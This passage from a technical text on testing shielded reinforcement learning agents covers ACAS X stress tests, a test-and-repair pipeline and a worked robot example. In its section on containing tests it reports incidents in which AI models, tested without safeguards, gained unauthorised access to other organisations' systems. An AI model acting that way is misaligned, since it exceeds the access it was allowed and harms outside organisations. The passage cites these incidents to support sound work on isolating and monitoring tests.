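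The software's internal state was not accessible, so the opponent controlled the simulator through its random seeds. The opponent could return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. Replaying them also lets developers reproduce every failure exactly.

The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a near collision, so the 18 per cent figure does not measure how often the system fails in general.

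Most failures in the two-aircraft tests combined several unlucky events, such as one aircraft turning sharply while the pilots were still reacting. The three-aircraft tests revealed a design problem. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then gave them all the same climb rate to follow, so none moved out of the others' way. The developers already knew about this and were working on it.

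Both investigations examined the same version of ACAS X, run 13, so they are a useful test of the argument that proof and testing complement each other.

| | Proof and table check | Adaptive stress testing |
|---|---|---|
| What it examined | the score table | the complete software with simulated pilots |
| Number of aircraft | two | two or three |
| Other aircraft's path | straight, at constant speed | could turn, climb and descend |
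| Sensors | perfect | no noise |
| If it finds no failure | proof of safety within the model | no proof |

The search found the problem with three aircraft, which the proof could not have done, but it could not have shown that any situation was safe. The methods also overlapped, since the developers' simulations had independently found a fault of the same kind as the unsafe "do not climb" instruction. Neither investigation included sensor noise, so both could have missed a failure caused by noisy measurements.

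Lee and colleagues also compared ACAS X with TCAS by running them side by side and rewarding the opponent when only one of them failed. Across 2,700 starting positions, the search found 28 near collisions that happened with a later version of ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 39 that happened only with TCAS. In some of the 28, ACAS X had waited longer before alerting the pilots, which is also how it avoids unnecessary alerts. ACAS X was safer overall, reducing the probability of a near collision by 17 to 54 per cent on three large sets of simulated encounters, but a developer who looked only at those averages would have missed the situations in which it was worse.

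### Ten steps in order

For a reinforcement learning agent, the steps could follow this order:

1. Write down the safety property and the risk threshold. Describe separately the harm that the tests should look for, so that the oracle does not copy a mistake in the property.
2. Build the environment model and list what it leaves out.
3. Compute the shield and test it with agents that propose unsafe actions.
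4. Train the policy, with or without the shield.
5. Test the bare policy in a simulator, starting close to boundary states.
6. Test the shielded agent in a simulator that departs from the model, for example in friction, delays or sensor errors.
7. Find the cause of each failure and correct the model, the policy or another faulty part.
8. Test again, using new situations as well as the old failures.
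9. Deploy the agent with the shield switched on.
10. Turn the interventions recorded during operation into new tests.

The pipeline tests the bare policy before the shielded agent because the shield would hide some of the policy's faults. The tester can start step 6 from the list made in step 2, although that list cannot include omissions that nobody has noticed.

The steps a developer must repeat after a correction depend on what changed. If only the policy changed, the developer can keep the old shield, which does not depend on the policy's weights, but must rebuild any map of verified regions. If the model changed, the developer needs a new shield, and the policy may then need more training because the new shield can send the agent into unfamiliar states.

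Step 7 is difficult because the same accident can have several causes. A useful log records the true state, the state the shield used, the action the policy proposed, the action the agent carried out, and the outcome.

| What the log shows | Likely fault | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that the model rules out or makes very unlikely | environment model | change the model and recompute the shield |
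| The shield used the wrong state | sensors, or the program that translates their readings | repair it, or include such errors in the model |
| The shield permitted an action it should have blocked | shield's program | repair the program |
| Harm occurred without breaking the safety property | specification | rewrite the property |
| No action met the threshold | equipment, site or an earlier decision | change one of these, or the requirement |
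| The agent stayed safe but did not finish its task | policy, or an over-cautious shield | retrain the policy or refine the model |

The translation program, which turns an observation into a state of the shield's model, is easy to overlook. Pranger and Könighofer leave it to the user to write. An error in it makes the shield look up the wrong entry even if the model and the sensors are correct. Their own grid worlds avoid this risk because the environment and the model use the same states.

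### Which links researchers have demonstrated

Studies have demonstrated most of the links between these steps, but usually one or two at a time.

| Link | Evidence | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| From model to shield to training | demonstrated by Pranger and Könighofer | software generated the model from the environment |
| From trained policy to boundary tests | demonstrated by Tappler and colleagues | the agents had no shields |
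| From shielded agent to tests outside the model | demonstrated by Georgescu and colleagues | the researchers chose the changes themselves instead of searching for them |
| From failed tests to a repaired policy and new tests | demonstrated by Tappler and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues | some repairs caused new failures |
| From new data to a corrected model and shield | demonstrated by Brorholt and colleagues | the data came from training, not from a search for failures |
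| From recorded interventions to new tests | a proposal | the closest method uses the records for training |

The method in the last row is by Nageshrao and others. According to Könighofer and colleagues, it records each time a safety check changes an agent's action and replays the situation so that the agent learns faster. The same records could serve as test cases, but that use needs its own evaluation.

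Pranger and Könighofer come close to an end-to-end study. Their workflow generates a model, computes a shield, trains an agent and measures its violations in one program, but it does not search for failures or correct the model afterwards. Mosaic combines enforcement with a search for failures, but bases both on the same model.

In the talk *Trusted Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer (2023) recommended repeated rounds of training, testing and repairing the agent for the later steps. Developers of learning agents often restart training from scratch when they find a fault, rather than fixing it and testing again as developers of ordinary software do. The talk also covered shields and learned models, but as separate lines of research.

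ACAS X went through a similar sequence in industry, from a model to a computed table, then to proofs, searches and corrections. This is good evidence that an organisation can follow such a sequence on a large system, but weaker evidence about learning agents, because the logic of ACAS X was computed from a known model, not learned through trial and error.

### Keeping the tests contained

Testing a bare policy means switching off a safeguard, so the test environment has to prevent harm by itself. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's AI models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models ran without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.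 Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but treats isolation as only one of several necessary layers, alongside monitoring and the model's own behaviour. Some tests cannot rely on isolation at all. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate incident in which UK government testers had deliberately given a model internet access. A tester should therefore check the isolation before each test instead of trusting the set-up's description, and should have a way to stop the run that does not depend on the agent. Anthropic had not anticipated the behaviour from its earlier tests, and has since added tests based on the incidents.

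### Correcting the ledge robot's model

Step 6 finally reveals the problem with the wet floor. Suppose the tester varies the floor's friction in the simulator and starts the shielded robot on the ledge. On a wet floor, it falls in 10 of 50 careful crossings. If the model's risk of 0.01 were right, the chance of so many falls would be less than one in ten billion. The log shows that the shield used the correct state and that the robot moved carefully, so the model must be wrong.

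The developer changes the risk of careful movement to 0.2 and, after similar tests, the risk of fast movement to 0.5. With the same threshold of 0.05, the new shield decides as follows:

| State | Action | Risk in the corrected model | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | careful | 0.2 | above the threshold, used only as a fallback |
| Ledge | fast | 0.5 | block |
| Start | corridor | 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 | permit |
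| Start | shortcut | 0.2 | block |

Fifty crossings give only a rough estimate of the risk of careful movement, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.34. The shield would make the same decisions anywhere in that range, so the developer does not need a more precise estimate to build it.

After the correction, the new shield makes a robot that prefers the shortcut take the corridor, which lowers its risk on the wet floor from 0.2 to 0.002.

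The robot in the running example already took the corridor, and the old shield already made it move carefully on the ledge. Its risk is 0.002 both before and after the correction, and the only difference is that the developer now knows the true figure. The corridor and careful movement are already the safest choices, so no policy, including a retrained one, can lower the risk.

Only a change to the robot or the site can lower the overall risk further. A barrier that halved the number of disturbances in the corridor would reduce it to 0.001. A rougher surface that cut the risk of a careful crossing to 0.02 would reduce the overall risk to 0.0002.

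The rougher surface would also lower the shortcut's risk to 0.02, which is below the threshold, so the shield would permit the shortcut again. A robot that preferred the shortcut would then fall in 2 per cent of episodes, ten times as often as before the improvement. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 would keep the shortcut blocked and leave careful movement as the fallback on the ledge. The developer therefore has to recompute the shield and test again even after a change that makes the site safer.

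The corrected model also assumes that the floor is always wet. If it is wet on only one day in ten, averaging over all days gives careful movement a risk of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.029. A shield based on that average would permit the shortcut every day, including the wet days when it leads to a fall one time in five. A better model would include the floor's condition in the state, provided that the robot can detect water. The shield could then permit the shortcut on dry days and block it on wet ones.

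### What to record after deployment

Suppose the floor stays wet and the robot completes 10,000 episodes with the corrected shield. It reaches the ledge about 100 times, and each time the policy proposes moving fast and the shield replaces the action. All 100 interventions reveal the same fault in the policy. Turning one of them into a test and repairing the policy would reduce the risk with the shield off from 0.005 to 0.002, but would not change the risk with the shield on.

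The shield's interventions reveal only the dangers that its model includes. If part of the corridor became slippery and the model did not include this, the shield would permit the robot's actions there and record nothing unusual. The developer therefore also needs to compare what happens with what the model predicts. The model predicts about 20 falls in 10,000 episodes, all from the ledge. A single fall in the corridor would show that the model is wrong again, and the developer would start the next test from the place where the robot fell.
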